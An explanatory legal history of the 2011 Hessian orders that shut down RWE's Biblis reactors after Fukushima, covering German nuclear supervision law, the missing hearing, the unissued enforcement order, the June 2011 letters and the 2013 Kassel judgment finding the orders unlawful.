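# Court rulings on the 2011 Biblis reactor shutdown order and the utilities' damages claims

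## The 2011 shutdown order and the German law it had to satisfy

Biblis is a nuclear power station on the Rhine in the German state of Hesse. In 2011 the utility RWE owned and ran its two reactors, Biblis A and Biblis B. On 18 March of that year, a week after the accident at the Japanese plant Fukushima Daiichi began, Hesse's environment ministry issued two shutdown orders. RWE had to stop Biblis A for three months and keep Biblis B, which was already off for maintenance, shut down for the same period. RWE complied and then sued. On 27 February 2013 the Hessian Administrative Court in Kassel, the state's higher administrative court, declared both orders unlawful, and the Federal Administrative Court let that result stand. RWE and two other utilities, E.ON and EnBW, also sued the federal and state governments in the civil courts, claiming about 875 million euros in all. EnBW and E.ON lost,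 and the utilities eventually withdrew all the claims.

These outcomes are compatible because German law treats the lawfulness of an order and the state's duty to pay for it as separate questions, decided by separate courts. Both depend on a fairly small set of rules that apply whenever a German authority urgently stops a licensed activity, so the case is also relevant to emergency stops in other fields, including orders to halt AI systems.

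### From Fukushima to the shutdown orders

In March 2011 Germany had 17 nuclear power reactors. Under the Atomic Energy Act, each lost its right to produce power once it had generated a fixed amount of electricity. Parliament had extended the reactors' working lives in December 2010 through the Eleventh Amendment, which increased that amount for each reactor, but by less for the older ones. The fullest account of what came next is the Hessischer Landtag's *Bericht des Untersuchungsausschusses 19/1* (2016), the report of a state parliament inquiry that heard twenty witnesses, including Chancellor Angela Merkel.

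| Date in 2011 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 March | An earthquake and a tsunami knock out power and cooling at Fukushima Daiichi; fuel melts in three reactors. |
| 12 March | Merkel announces a fresh check of safety requirements at German reactors. |
| 14 March | The federal government announces a three-month "moratorium" on the lifetime extension. |
| 15 March | Merkel meets the premiers of the states with nuclear plants. The seven oldest reactors are to go offline for three months, and the federal environment ministry names section 19(3) of the Atomic Energy Act as the legal basis. |
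| 16 March | The federal environment ministry sends the states a letter with the legal basis and the reasons for the orders. |
| 18 March | Hesse issues the shutdown orders. RWE takes Biblis A off the grid. |
| 1 April | RWE sues in the Hessian Administrative Court. |
| 18 June | The shutdown orders expire. |
| 6 August | The Thirteenth Amendment to the Atomic Energy Act takes effect and ends operation at Biblis A and B for good. |

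Before the orders expired, the federal government decided on 30 May to close the affected reactors permanently and approved the necessary bills on 6 June (Schulze 2011, *Rechtsfragen zum „Atom-Moratorium“ der Bundesregierung*).

The moratorium had no legal force, and the word caused much confusion. On 14 March Merkel spoke of suspending the lifetime extension. When a journalist asked whether this needed a change in the law, she answered that she thought it needed a conversation with the operators. Taken literally, this was a proposal for the government to suspend an Act of parliament by its own decision. *„Moratorium“ der Verlängerung der Laufzeit von Kernkraftwerken* (2011), a paper by the federal parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages), explained that the government could not do this because Article 20(3) of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution,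 binds the executive to statute. The paper added that a supportive resolution in parliament does not change this.

Merkel adopted a more modest reading in parliament on 17 March, under which the states' supervisory authorities would order individual reactors to stop, using their existing powers under the Atomic Energy Act. An opposition group had offered to help pass a shutdown law the following week, but she declined because the existing Act allowed the authorities to act at once. The two orders that bound RWE came from the Hesse state ministry and had to meet the ordinary conditions for such orders. World Nuclear News' *Court rules Biblis closure unlawful* later wrongly described Hesse as enforcing a decree by the Chancellor.

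Other states also ordered other companies to shut down reactors. The research service reported in a companion paper, *Anordnung der vorübergehenden und endgültigen Einstellung des Betriebs von Kernkraftwerken* (2011), that EnBW took Neckarwestheim I and Philippsburg 1 off the grid on 16 March, and E.ON took Isar 1 off on 17 March and Unterweser on 18 March. Vattenfall's Brunsbüttel and Krümmel reactors had been offline since 2007.

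### Who was involved, and what the orders required

The order was addressed to RWE Power AG, the RWE subsidiary that owned and operated the plant. The Hessian environment ministry under Lucia Puttrich, which supervised Biblis, issued the order and represented the defendant, the state of Hesse, in court. The federal environment ministry under Norbert Röttgen supplied the legal basis and most of the reasoning, which the other states with affected reactors adopted almost word for word, but it did not issue a shutdown order itself.

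The operative part of the order for Biblis A was a single sentence that required RWE to end power operation without delay for three months. The order for Biblis B prohibited a restart before three months had passed. Puttrich's state secretary, Mark Weinmeister, signed both around midday on 18 March. The ministry faxed them to RWE at 12:51, and the head of the plant confirmed receipt of the originals an hour later.

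In the Biblis A order, which the Hessischer Landtag inquiry reprinted in full, the ministry relied on section 19(3) and wrote that a suspected danger was enough for a temporary shutdown. It said that in nuclear law such a suspicion exists as soon as justified uncertainties make it impossible to rule out damage completely. In its view, the authorities had to check after the events in Japan whether scenarios they had not previously considered called for a new assessment. This question arose especially for older plants, so the federal government and the state premiers had decided to take those plants offline during the check, as a matter of "utmost precaution". The ministry added that its federal counterpart had asked for uniform action across the states.

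In a further paragraph, the ministry addressed the hearing, the chance to comment that an authority must normally give before it issues such an order. It considered a formal hearing unnecessary because RWE already knew the essential contents of the order and had commented on them in the media. The order closed with a notice that RWE could sue in Kassel within one month. Apart from the reactor's age, the reasons contain nothing specific to Biblis. They also don't include an immediate enforcement order, the separate declaration that lets an authority keep an order in force while a lawsuit against it is pending.

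Because of the maintenance schedule, RWE lost more operating time at Biblis A than at Biblis B. Biblis A was running, and its next long outage was due to start on 17 June, one day before the orders expired, so RWE lost nearly three months in which it had expected the reactor to produce electricity. Biblis B had been offline since 25 February for an overhaul planned to last until 22 May, so the restart ban took away a little under four weeks of planned operation.

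### When section 19(3) allows a shutdown

Section 19 of the Atomic Energy Act governs the supervision of existing nuclear plants. Under section 19(3), the supervisory authority may order the operator to remove a condition that breaches the Act, a regulation made under it, the licence, or a requirement that the authority added later. It may also order the operator to remove a condition from which dangers to life, health or property can arise through ionising radiation. The provision lists measures that the authority may take "in particular", including protective measures at the plant and, under number 3 of the second sentence, a temporary stop to its operation. The authority may order a permanent stop only if the operator lacks a required licence or the authorities have revoked it with final effect.

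All German reactors had licences in March 2011, and the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages knew of no breach of any later requirement. That left the second kind of condition, which depends on what "danger" means.

Under settled German police law, a danger exists when a situation, if nobody intervenes, is sufficiently likely to lead to harm. The greater the possible harm, the lower the required likelihood. Even a quite small probability of a reactor accident can therefore be a danger, though it must rest on some kind of experience rather than imagination alone.

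Suspected danger (*Gefahrenverdacht*) ranks below danger and exists where facts make harm seem possible but do not yet establish a danger. Schulze gives the example of a reactor designed to withstand a defined set of accidents. There is a danger if it is certain that the plant could not control one of them, but only a suspected danger if the operator has merely failed to prove that it could. Residual risk ranks lower still and is the risk that the public has to accept once the operator has taken every precaution that science and technology require.

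In 2011 it was unsettled whether a suspected danger was enough under section 19(3). The research service found no decision by the highest courts on the point, and legal scholars disagreed. Those who required a real danger pointed to the protection that a licence gives its holder. Before granting a licence, the authority must consider remote risks as well as dangers (section 7(2) no. 3 of the Act). They argued that if it could reopen those remote risks whenever it liked, any hypothetical accident would be reason enough to stop a licensed plant, and the licence would be worth little. The other camp, which included the Higher Administrative Court of Schleswig-Holstein in a 1994 judgment, read licensing and supervision as parts of one system with one standard of precaution. It also argued that section 19(3) covers a condition from which dangers "can arise", which is looser than requiring the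 condition itself to be dangerous. Röttgen publicly took this second view on the day of the Biblis orders.

A related dispute was whether intervening against a licensed plant requires something new. Many scholars held that an authority may intervene only if the facts have changed or it has learned something the licensing authority did not know, so a change of mind about known facts is not enough. It is less clear what counts as learning something. Some of these scholars accepted an advance in science and technology, even where the plant and its surroundings had not changed. An accident abroad could plausibly qualify or not, depending on what it revealed.

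The research service saw no such dispute on two other points. The authority has to show that the conditions of section 19(3) are met, so the operator need not prove that its plant is safe. The authority also has to examine each plant separately, though it has some latitude in judging how serious a danger is. It may order a temporary stop to gain time for a safety check, which according to the research service is the most common use of the provision, but the conditions of section 19(3) must still be met.

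### Discretion and proportionality

Even when the conditions are met, section 19(3) provides only that the authority *may* act. This discretion covers both whether to intervene and which measure to choose. The authority must weigh both questions itself, in line with the purpose of the power (section 40 of the Administrative Procedure Act). A court checks only whether the authority stayed within the legal limits and used the power for its proper purpose (section 114 of the Code of Administrative Court Procedure). An authority that weighs nothing, for instance because it wrongly believes it has no choice, makes an error even if proper weighing might have led to the same result. The authority loses its discretion over whether to act only when the situation is so threatening that inaction would itself be unlawful.

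A proportionate measure must be suitable, meaning that it helps to achieve its aim, and necessary, meaning that no milder measure would work equally well. Its burden must also not be out of proportion to its benefit. The research service's paper gives an example from the related rules on revoking a licence. Before the authority revokes a licence, it must ask whether an additional safety requirement would solve the problem, because that would leave the operator with a working plant. Schulze adds that the constitution guarantees equal treatment in Article 3(1) of the Basic Law, so an authority that stops some reactors and spares others needs a difference between them that is related to the risk and weighty enough to justify the decision.

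### The hearing, and what happens if it is missing

Section 28 of the Administrative Procedure Act requires an authority to let a person comment on the relevant facts before it issues an order that interferes with that person's rights. Hesse has its own Act with corresponding provisions under the same numbers, and the Biblis order cites the Hessian Act. An official in the Hessian ministry later wrote in a memo, drawing on a standard legal commentary, that this hearing helps to clarify the facts, makes the procedure transparent and makes people more willing to accept the result. In ordinary cases, the ministry sent the operator the planned order and set a deadline for a reply.

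Section 28(2) allows an authority to skip the hearing if the circumstances of the case do not call for one, and it gives a non-exhaustive list of typical situations. The most important for emergencies is that an immediate decision appears necessary, because delay would be dangerous or because the public interest demands it. The authority may also skip the hearing if holding one would make it miss a deadline that matters for the decision, if it accepts the facts as the person has stated them, if it is issuing similar orders in large numbers, or if it is merely enforcing an earlier order. Section 28(3) rules out a hearing if a compelling public interest stands against it.

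If the authority fails to hold a required hearing, the order is unlawful, but Section 45 lets the authority cure the mistake by holding the hearing afterwards. It can do so even during court proceedings, as long as the case is still before a court that examines facts. The late hearing must serve the same purpose as a timely one, so the authority must invite comments and then seriously consider whether to keep the order. It is not enough for the two sides to exchange written arguments in court.

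Under section 46, a person cannot have an order annulled solely because of an uncured procedural error if the error obviously did not influence the decision. The clearest case is one in which the law permitted only one decision. This is much harder to show where the authority had discretion, since comments from the person affected might have led it to choose differently or to wait. By its wording, section 46 only bars annulment and does not make the order lawful.

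### What a lawsuit does to an order

An order applies to its recipient from the moment it is received. Under section 80(1) of the Code of Administrative Court Procedure, however, a lawsuit against the order normally has suspensive effect, which means that the authority cannot enforce the order until the case is over and the recipient may meanwhile act as if it did not apply. The rule protects people from orders that would do irreversible damage before a judge had reviewed them. It is especially powerful against a three-month measure, because a lawsuit can easily take longer than that.

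Under section 80(2), the authority can issue an immediate enforcement order, which removes the lawsuit's suspensive effect, if the public interest or another party's overriding interest requires the order to apply during the lawsuit. Section 80(3) requires the authority to explain in writing why this particular order cannot wait. It can omit these reasons only for an emergency measure against an imminent threat to life, health or property, which it must label as such. The person challenging the order can then ask the court under section 80(5) to restore the suspensive effect, and the court decides quickly, on a provisional view of the case.

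### Federal commissioned administration

Germany's states carry out most federal laws, usually with considerable independence. Nuclear supervision is an exception because Section 24 of the Atomic Energy Act places it under federal commissioned administration (*Bundesauftragsverwaltung*). The states act in their own name, but Article 85(3) of the Basic Law requires them to follow instructions from the responsible federal ministry.

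Lawyers divide the resulting powers into two kinds. The power to decide the substance (*Sachkompetenz*) initially belongs to the state, but the federal ministry can take it over and decide what the state must do and why. The power to act towards outside parties (*Wahrnehmungskompetenz*) always stays with the state. A state official therefore signs the order even if the federal ministry dictated every word, and a company that wants to challenge it sues the state.

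No one disputed who had signed the Biblis order, but the federal and Hessian ministries came to disagree over who had decided its substance. Puttrich told the Hessischer Landtag inquiry that the federal government had set the legal basis and the procedure for every state concerned and that Hesse had to comply. Röttgen testified that the states had been responsible throughout and that he had made clear there would be no federal instruction, even if a state considered the shutdown unlawful. Puttrich said the dispute began only in June 2011, near the end of the three-month shutdown period.

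### Which court decides what

Administrative courts judge whether an order was lawful. Disputes about nuclear power stations start in a higher administrative court (section 48 of the Code of Administrative Court Procedure), so the Hessian Administrative Court in Kassel heard RWE's two cases, 6 C 824/11.T and 6 C 825/11.T, at first instance. The Federal Administrative Court in Leipzig reviews only points of law, and only with leave. Hesse sought leave in both cases and failed, according to *Gerichts- und Anwaltskosten aus den Biblis-Urteilen*, a question in the state parliament by Schmitt, Gremmels and other Social Democrats. *Relevanz von Verfahrensfehlern und Anlagensicherheit*, by Gärditz, dates the decision in the first case, 7 B 18.13, to 20 December 2013. Neither court could award RWE compensation. Damages are a matter for the civil courts, as World Nuclear News noted in its report on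 the Kassel judgment, and a company claiming them must meet the further conditions of official liability (*Amtshaftung*), which include fault by an official.

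## How RWE's lawsuit continued after the order expired

RWE sued on 1 April 2011, asking the Hessian Administrative Court to annul the shutdown orders. Because Hesse had not ordered immediate enforcement, RWE was free to restart Biblis A once it had sued. It never did, and the orders expired on 18 June before any court had ruled on them.

### The enforcement order that Hesse drafted but did not issue

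The ministries had expected the lawsuit. In late March there were reports that the utilities might sue and that the oldest reactors could then return to the grid during the moratorium. According to the Hessischer Landtag inquiry, the state and federal environment ministries discussed this on 24 March and agreed to respond uniformly. Guntram Finke, who headed the nuclear department in Hesse's ministry, wrote in an email four days later that the plan was for the states to order immediate enforcement only in response to a lawsuit, and for the federal ministry to help with the reasons.

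The federal ministry sent those reasons on 31 March, in a letter that Röttgen had approved. In it, the ministry named no defect at Biblis or any other plant and conceded that an accident was unlikely. But it argued that an accident could cause such extreme damage that it was in the public interest to remove the risk at once while experts investigated. The day before, the Reactor Safety Commission, the ministry's expert advisory panel, had unanimously adopted a programme of checks, which the ministry cited as evidence that the investigation was needed. The ministry added that the checks would burden the operators as little as possible, because nearly all of Germany's nuclear experts would work on them and the first results would arrive by May.

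When RWE sued the next day, an official in Hesse drafted an immediate enforcement order that repeated the federal reasons almost word for word. The ministry held back the draft after a phone call between Finke and Gerald Hennenhöfer, who headed the reactor safety department at the federal ministry. Hennenhöfer suggested waiting until RWE prepared to restart. He said that Röttgen considered RWE's conduct politically significant and wanted the company to take its own position first.

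Hesse wrote to RWE the same day, acknowledging that the lawsuit had suspensive effect and that operating Biblis A was now legally possible. It required RWE to report any decision to restart before heating the primary circuit, the loop that carries heat away from the reactor core. If RWE decided to restart within the three months and before the experts had finished their checks, the ministry intended to order immediate enforcement.

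The federal and Hessian governments later disagreed about who had made this decision, as they did about the shutdown itself. Röttgen testified that the choice belonged to the states and that his ministry had only offered help with the reasons. The Hessian witnesses said they had followed federal instructions. Finke argued that a state unable to justify the content of an order could certainly not justify its urgency. In his own note of the call, Finke recorded a suggestion from Hennenhöfer, which fits Röttgen's account, but within hours Hesse did exactly what Hennenhöfer had suggested.

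### Why Biblis A stayed off

Hesse's nuclear department recorded in a memo of 11 May that Biblis A was ready to start at any time and that RWE did not need the ministry's consent. According to the memo, RWE was waiting. It made no preparations for a restart, but it also avoided maintenance that would have ruled out a quick one. Spiegel Online reported at the time that, by experts' estimates, each idle day cost RWE about one million euros in profit. At that rate, RWE gave up nearly 80 million euros between the day it sued and the start of the reactor's planned outage on 17 June.

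RWE's statements on the day of the lawsuit were contradictory. It said it was suing to protect its shareholders' interests and that it supported the government's safety review. It also said it would not prepare to restart Biblis A during the legal dispute, but withdrew this a few hours later. RWE now said that the question of a restart would not arise if the authority ordered immediate enforcement. If the authority did not, RWE would have to assume that the government saw no danger. Spiegel Online concluded that RWE wanted Hesse to issue the stricter order, because the board could then justify the idle reactor to shareholders who might otherwise sue. The wording of RWE's second statement supports this reading.

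Jürgen Großmann, RWE's chief executive at the time, told the inquiry that RWE had always wanted to run Biblis A for as long as it had a licence. He also described a heated public mood in which people had tried to get onto the site. When a member of the inquiry asked why RWE had not restarted the reactor after suing, although this was legally and technically possible, Großmann said he could not comment.

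Other parts of Großmann's testimony suggest a commercial reason. He explained that a nuclear plant begins to earn money only once it has been running stably, which takes days or weeks, and that a restart made no economic sense if the state would soon stop the plant again. He made the second point about June, but it applied equally in April, because Hesse had announced that it would intervene and the reporting duty gave it time to do so before the reactor produced any electricity.

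The threat also delayed judicial review. Because Hesse did not issue the immediate enforcement order, RWE could not ask the court for a quick provisional ruling.

The safety review, the stated purpose of the shutdown, ended a month before the orders expired, when the Reactor Safety Commission delivered its results on 16 May. Siegfried de Witt, the lawyer who represented Hesse in the case, told the inquiry that the commission had found neither a danger nor a suspected danger, even at the older plants. He said this while criticising the federal ministry, so his summary calls for some caution. On 20 May Finke asked the federal ministry whether the shutdown still had to continue. On 15 June, three days before the orders expired, Hesse received the ministry's answer that evaluating the results had been Hesse's job. Hesse had left the orders in place in the meantime.

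### The letters of June 2011

The shutdown orders ended on 18 June, and the Thirteenth Amendment took effect only on 6 August. The federal government had announced on 30 May that the reactors would stay closed, but for those seven weeks neither an order nor a statute prohibited RWE from operating Biblis. Biblis A was about to begin its long-planned outage, so discussion of a restart focused on Biblis B.

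On 6 June Großmann, RWE's chief executive, wrote to Volker Bouffier, the premier of Hesse, that RWE could soon restart Biblis B. Ronald Pofalla, the minister in charge of Merkel's chancellery, had promised Großmann written notice by then that Bouffier would prevent a restart, and Großmann asked when it would arrive. RWE was already suing Hesse over the earlier shutdown.

Bouffier was in the United States with Merkel, so his office passed the letter to the state environment ministry, which drafted a reply. In the draft, Bouffier expected RWE not to use its "formal right" to restart Biblis B and warned that the nuclear supervisors would otherwise stop it, in agreement with the federal environment ministry. Karin Gätcke, an official in Bouffier's office, asked whether the federal government would go along with this. After Bouffier returned, he and Gätcke removed the word "formal", added a reference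 to future cooperation between RWE and the Hessian authorities, and wrote that the supervisors would act "also on behalf of" the federal ministry.

Bouffier sent the reply on 13 June. In the final version, he acknowledged that RWE had a right to restart Biblis B and announced that Hesse would take action if RWE did so. He did not name a legal basis for such action. Röttgen told the inquiry that the state can do nothing against a company that has a right to operate, and that he had made no agreement with Hesse to intervene. Bouffier said he had relied on the federal government's public announcement and assumed the government had a sound legal argument in mind.

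Witnesses also disagreed about the letter's legal significance. Bouffier, Puttrich and Gätcke called it a political letter without legal effect, since a premier has no power to issue orders under nuclear law. Großmann said it gave him legal certainty. He expected a binding order as soon as RWE prepared a restart, and he saw no point in spending money on restarting the plant. On 16 June RWE announced that Biblis B would stay off and said this also respected politicians' wishes.

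### Evidence for and against an arrangement

In January 2015 the German television programme *Monitor* reported on the exchange. Media reports alleged that Pofalla, Großmann and Bouffier had arranged the letters to make it easier for RWE to claim damages. All three denied this before the inquiry.

The best evidence for an arrangement is Großmann's letter, which mentions Pofalla's promise and was written more than three years before the allegation. Großmann repeated to the inquiry that Pofalla had given him this assurance. Pofalla's diary showed that the two men met on 29 April, spoke by telephone on 3 May and had dinner with their partners in Hamburg on 7 May.

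Großmann also struggled to explain why he needed a letter, since the federal government had announced a week earlier that the reactor would not return to the grid. He answered that a newspaper report did not bind anyone and that he wanted the position in writing, partly to protect himself against RWE's shareholders. But on 31 May, the plant's managers had told Hesse that RWE was not planning to restart Biblis B, even after 18 June. Without such plans, RWE had little practical use for a warning against restarting, except to show it to shareholders or a court.

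Pofalla denied promising anything. He said the chancellery had no authority over individual reactors and that his talks with the utilities, which opposed the nuclear phase-out, had mostly been arguments. He had found neither letter in the chancellery's files. The last contact in his diary was a month before the letters, whereas Großmann placed the relevant conversation in late May or early June. Großmann also said they had not discussed damages or the lawsuit at the dinner.

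The Hessian files look like ordinary correspondence. Gätcke testified that Großmann's letter surprised her and that she did not know how to handle it. The ministry then drafted a reply, as it usually did for letters to the premier, and the successive versions survive. If Bouffier had already settled the matter with Pofalla, his office would hardly have needed to ask whether the federal government would support the reply. Bouffier called the allegation gross nonsense because it implied he had deliberately harmed his own state.

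The documents show that Großmann asked for a written threat and that Bouffier gave him one. Accounts conflict on whether Pofalla had promised it, although the letter of 6 June supports Großmann's. None of the correspondence shows that the three men meant to increase RWE's damages, and the drafts are evidence that Bouffier was not involved in such a plan.

The exchange probably made no difference to how much electricity RWE produced. In mid-April RWE had extended the overhaul of Biblis B from 22 May to 15 June. A pump in the cooling system then failed because of a defective seal, and RWE still lacked some of the approvals it needed to complete the work. The inquiry found that Biblis B could not have restarted before the Thirteenth Amendment took effect. Hesse's ministry declared the overhaul complete only on 26 January 2012.

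### How a court can rule on an order that has lapsed

RWE's lawsuit originally asked the court to annul the shutdown orders, but after 18 June the orders had expired and could no longer be annulled. German law allows a claimant in this position to continue the case by asking the court to declare that the order was unlawful. This is called a *Fortsetzungsfeststellungsklage*, a continued action for a declaration. Under section 113(1) of the Code of Administrative Court Procedure, the claimant needs a legitimate interest in the declaration beyond wanting confirmation of having been right.

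RWE changed its claims accordingly. It wanted to sue for damages in the civil courts, and a declaration would help it prove that the orders had been unlawful. After the phase-out had become law, the Öko-Institut, a German environmental research institute, wrote in a paper that the political decision was final but that the courts would be dealing with the consequences for the operators for some time.

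On 4 July 2012 the Hessian Administrative Court issued interim judgments that decided only whether RWE's changed claims were admissible. It held that they were, because RWE seriously intended to sue for damages and such a suit was not obviously hopeless.

This test is fairly easy to pass. The claimant must seriously intend to sue but need not have done so yet. After the Federal Administrative Court had rejected Hesse's complaints, Schmitt and colleagues still described a damages suit as a threat to the state. The second condition keeps an administrative court from considering a declaration that could not possibly help the claimant. The court does not have to predict who would win, so RWE could not be sure from the interim judgments that a civil court would award it anything.

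A court's ability to declare an expired order unlawful matters for short emergency orders, because most of them will expire before a court rules. The Hessian Administrative Court took 15 months to decide that RWE's claims were admissible and almost 23 months to decide the case. If a case ended when the order expired, an authority could avoid a final judgment by keeping its orders short, even if it issued them repeatedly.

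The protection still depends on what the claimant can gain from a declaration. A claimant also has a recognised interest if there is a concrete risk that the authority will issue the same kind of order again. RWE would have had trouble showing such a risk in 2012, because the Thirteenth Amendment had already ended operation at both reactors. Its planned damages suit therefore allowed the case to continue. A company that had lost no money, or had no plausible claim to compensation, would have been in a weaker position.

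It also helped that RWE sued early, eleven weeks before the shutdown orders expired. As a rule, German administrative courts accept a planned damages suit as a sufficient interest only if the order lapsed after the claimant had gone to court. A company that sues after the order has lapsed must go directly to the civil courts, which can examine themselves whether the order was lawful. If an order lasted only a few days, its recipient would find it much harder to sue in time.

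### The judgment of 27 February 2013

The court ruled twenty months after the shutdown orders had expired. According to the Hessischer Landtag report, the court found the orders unlawful on two grounds, each sufficient by itself.

The procedural ground was that Hesse's environment ministry had not properly heard RWE before issuing the orders. The substantive grounds were that the conditions of section 19(3) were not met, that the ministry had not exercised its discretion properly, and that the shutdown was disproportionate.

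Because the two grounds were independent, Hesse could not change the result by refuting only one of them. If the court had relied on the missing hearing alone, Hesse could have maintained that the shutdown was justified and that the ministry had only made a procedural mistake. If it had relied only on section 19(3), a higher court might have read the provision more generously and reversed the judgment. Finke and other Hessian witnesses stressed this independence for their own purposes, telling the inquiry that Hesse would have lost even if it had held the hearing later, because the orders would still have been unlawful in substance.

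The two grounds also shaped the political argument that followed. Dorn (2013), a Green member of the state parliament, called on the state government in *Moratorium für Atomkraftwerk Biblis vom März 2011 war rechtswidrig* to answer questions about the shutdown in the environment committee. In the parliamentary debate, Puttrich defended her ministry's decision not to hold a hearing and blamed the federal environment ministry for the substantive faults. She could less easily shift responsibility for the lack of a hearing, since dealing with RWE directly was always Hesse's task.

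## Why the Hessian court found the grounds for the order insufficient

The court found three substantive errors in the order, concerning the conditions of section 19(3), the Hessian ministry's use of its discretion and the proportionality of the shutdown. Under German law, any one of these errors makes an order unlawful. The Hessischer Landtag report states the findings in one sentence and refers to the case files for the court's reasoning. But the order's weaknesses are not hard to identify, because it was short and lawyers had already criticised it on all three points in 2011.

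### The government's argument

The government had a better argument than the thin wording of the order suggests. It read section 19(3) as covering a suspected danger, and some courts had ruled along similar lines. Besides the Schleswig-Holstein judgment of 1994, the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages cited a non-final ruling on the Obrigheim reactor by the higher administrative court of Baden-Württemberg. On that view, supervisors have grounds to act if the authorities could no longer license the plant today. A licence requires every precaution that is necessary under current science and technology, so a plant can fall below the standard as science advances, even if the plant itself has not changed.

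The government presented Fukushima as an advance in scientific knowledge. Merkel told parliament that the accident had shown that something science considered impossible could happen. The research service thought the government could describe this as new scientific knowledge, which at least some scholars accepted as a reason to act against a plant that had not itself changed. The legal scholar Frenz, whose article Schulze discusses, added that nuclear law has always required inferring future risks from past events.

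There is also a case for acting early, because even a small probability of a reactor accident can justify intervention, and the authority may not know that probability until it has investigated. If it had to prove a defect before stopping a reactor, the reactor would keep running while the authority knew least about the risk. The operator loses some months of income during a temporary stop but keeps its licence.

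The ministry had a convincing case for checking German reactors after an accident abroad, but to shut down Biblis A it also needed a reason to suspect a problem at that reactor.

### What a suspected danger requires

Schulze agreed with the government that a suspected danger is enough under section 19(3), but he still considered the orders unlawful. In his view, the wording of the provision requires indications at the particular plant that continued operation would exceed the residual risk. The courts had already settled that a general risk cannot justify closing a reactor permanently, and section 19(3) requires the same kind of dangerous condition for a temporary stop. On this reading, the short duration of a stop does not lower the threshold and matters only later, when the authority weighs the burden of the measure against its benefit.

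Germany's nuclear safety rules make this test fairly concrete by defining the accidents that a plant must be able to control and requiring proof of sufficient precautions at each of four levels of protection. According to Schulze, missing precautions at any level amount to a danger, and missing proof amounts to a suspected danger. Operators of older plants do not have to comply formally with every later technical rule, but their plants must still be able to control these accidents.

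The ministry could therefore have established a suspected danger by naming an accident and explaining why it doubted that Biblis could control it. After Fukushima, an obvious example was the loss of power for cooling. The ministry would then have had to explain what might cut off the power at a plant on the Rhine and why the existing proof for the emergency supply was no longer valid. Schulze also considered the power supply, but without such details he saw only a general danger.

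The ministry referred to scenarios that the authorities had not previously considered, but it did not name one. Its definition of a suspected danger covered any justified uncertainty about possible damage. That is too broad to be useful, because nobody can completely rule out damage at any reactor. The definition includes even the residual risk that the law expects the public to accept. According to the Hessischer Landtag, the Reactor Safety Commission was to use the three months to reassess "possible residual risks". The authorities therefore described the purpose of the shutdown in terms of a risk that does not normally allow them to intervene.

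Schulze wrote that the authorities had not properly assessed the danger at any of the seven plants he considered. The Hessischer Landtag's account supports this for Biblis. Its heading on the state ministry's internal discussions of 14 March notes that the events in Japan were not directly transferable to Biblis A and B. Its heading on the final draft of the order notes that the draft lacked any independent safety reasoning. The ministry had taken most of its reasons from the federal letter. World Nuclear News' *German nuclear shutdown unlawful* (2014) also criticised the states for acting without independent regulatory advice on the safety of the plants. The Reactor Safety Commission did not adopt its programme of checks until twelve days after the order, which supports this criticism.

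The government also had to explain what had changed. Ewer and Behnsen, whom Schulze followed on this point, argued that Fukushima could justify intervention only if it had revealed a previously unrecognised risk factor. If the authorities already knew the risk, they were deciding to tolerate less of it, and that decision belongs to parliament, or to the government when it makes regulations under a statute. Schulze also used this argument to answer Frenz, whose remark about learning from past events rested on a court decision about the legislature. That decision did not show that a supervisory authority could change the accepted level of risk by itself.

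The lifetime extension of December 2010 made this problem worse. The research service concluded that the government and its parliamentary majority had evidently seen no sufficiently likely danger at that time from the older reactors. It added that even in March 2011 the government did not seem to claim a danger based on new facts.

A week after the accident began, the authorities already knew some facts about it, such as the loss of power and cooling, and the ministry could have explained which of them raised a question about Biblis. In the government's defence, nobody could yet say with confidence whether the accident had revealed an unknown weakness, and the review was meant to find out.

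Durner and Paus (2012), in *Das plötzliche Ende des Ausstiegs aus dem Ausstieg*, present the problem as an exam case for law students, in which a minister has two old reactors inspected after the Japanese accident. The inspectors find no raised radiation and no concrete sign of a weakness, but the minister takes the reactors offline for three months anyway to allow a new risk assessment. Hesse was in a slightly better position than this minister because it acted before the inspection and could say that the answer was still open. Even so, an open question about all reactors did not establish a fact about any particular one.

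Without such facts, the order's grounds were insufficient whether section 19(3) requires a real danger or only a suspected one, because the ministry had shown neither. The Kassel ruling is therefore poor evidence for the strict view that a suspected danger can never justify a temporary stop. A civil court in Bonn later took a similar view of the order against EnBW.

### Why the reactors' age did not fill the gap

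The ministry relied on only one characteristic of Biblis, its age. The federal government had set the cutoff at the end of 1980, and both reactors were older than that.

The authorities used age, a rough guide to risk, to decide which reactors had to stop, even though they planned to check all 17. The criterion had some merit, because engineers designed the older reactors to earlier standards and parliament gave older plants a smaller extension in 2010. Starting with the oldest is also sensible if inspectors cannot examine every reactor at once.

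Schulze looked for a connection between the age of the plants and the lesson from Japan. The newly recognised risk would have to exist at the older plants, while the newer ones were protected from it, for instance by better backup power. He named Krümmel in Germany and Forsmark in Sweden as plants whose later start had not made them safe. Forsmark is particularly awkward for the government because part of its emergency power supply failed in 2006, the kind of problem that Fukushima had highlighted.

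The government also applied the age limit inconsistently. The reactors that were to stay off during the review were the seven oldest and Krümmel, which was newer. There were good reasons to include Krümmel, which had a history of technical trouble, but they had to do with its condition rather than its age. The authorities could have assessed the condition of the other seven in the same way.

The order's reliance on the reactors' age affected two of the court's findings. Under section 19(3), age alone did not show that Biblis might be unable to control a particular accident. On the exercise of discretion, age did not explain why RWE had to stop its reactors while operators of newer ones could continue. Schulze thought this difference raised a problem under the constitutional guarantee of equal treatment and that the authorities should have examined every plant for the newly recognised risk.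 A technical comparison could have met both objections. For example, if the emergency generators at the pre-1980 plants had been more exposed to flooding than those at later plants, the age limit would have reflected a real difference in safety.

### How the ministry failed to exercise its discretion

Even if there had been a suspected danger at Biblis, the Hessian ministry would have had to decide for itself whether to act and which measure to take. As reasons for the shutdown, the order cited the political decision to take the older plants offline and the federal ministry's request for uniform action. RWE could see from this who had made the decision, but the order hardly explained why it was right for Biblis.

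Schulze doubted that the authorities had properly exercised their discretion over whether to intervene or which measure to choose. They had based the decision to intervene entirely on the reactors' age. He also found it unclear why they had chosen a temporary stop over the protective measures that section 19(3) lists first, which allow a supervisor to tell an operator to improve the plant while it continues to run.

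Hesse was partly excused because it applied nuclear law on the federal government's behalf, under federal commissioned administration, but one of the two authorities still had to weigh whether to shut Biblis down. If the federal ministry had taken over the substance of the decision, it had to consider Biblis individually, but it had sent the same reasons to every state concerned. If it had left the decision to the states, as Röttgen claimed, Hesse had a choice but treated the matter as settled. The order was defective in both cases, although who was to blame depends heavily on which authority was responsible for the decision.

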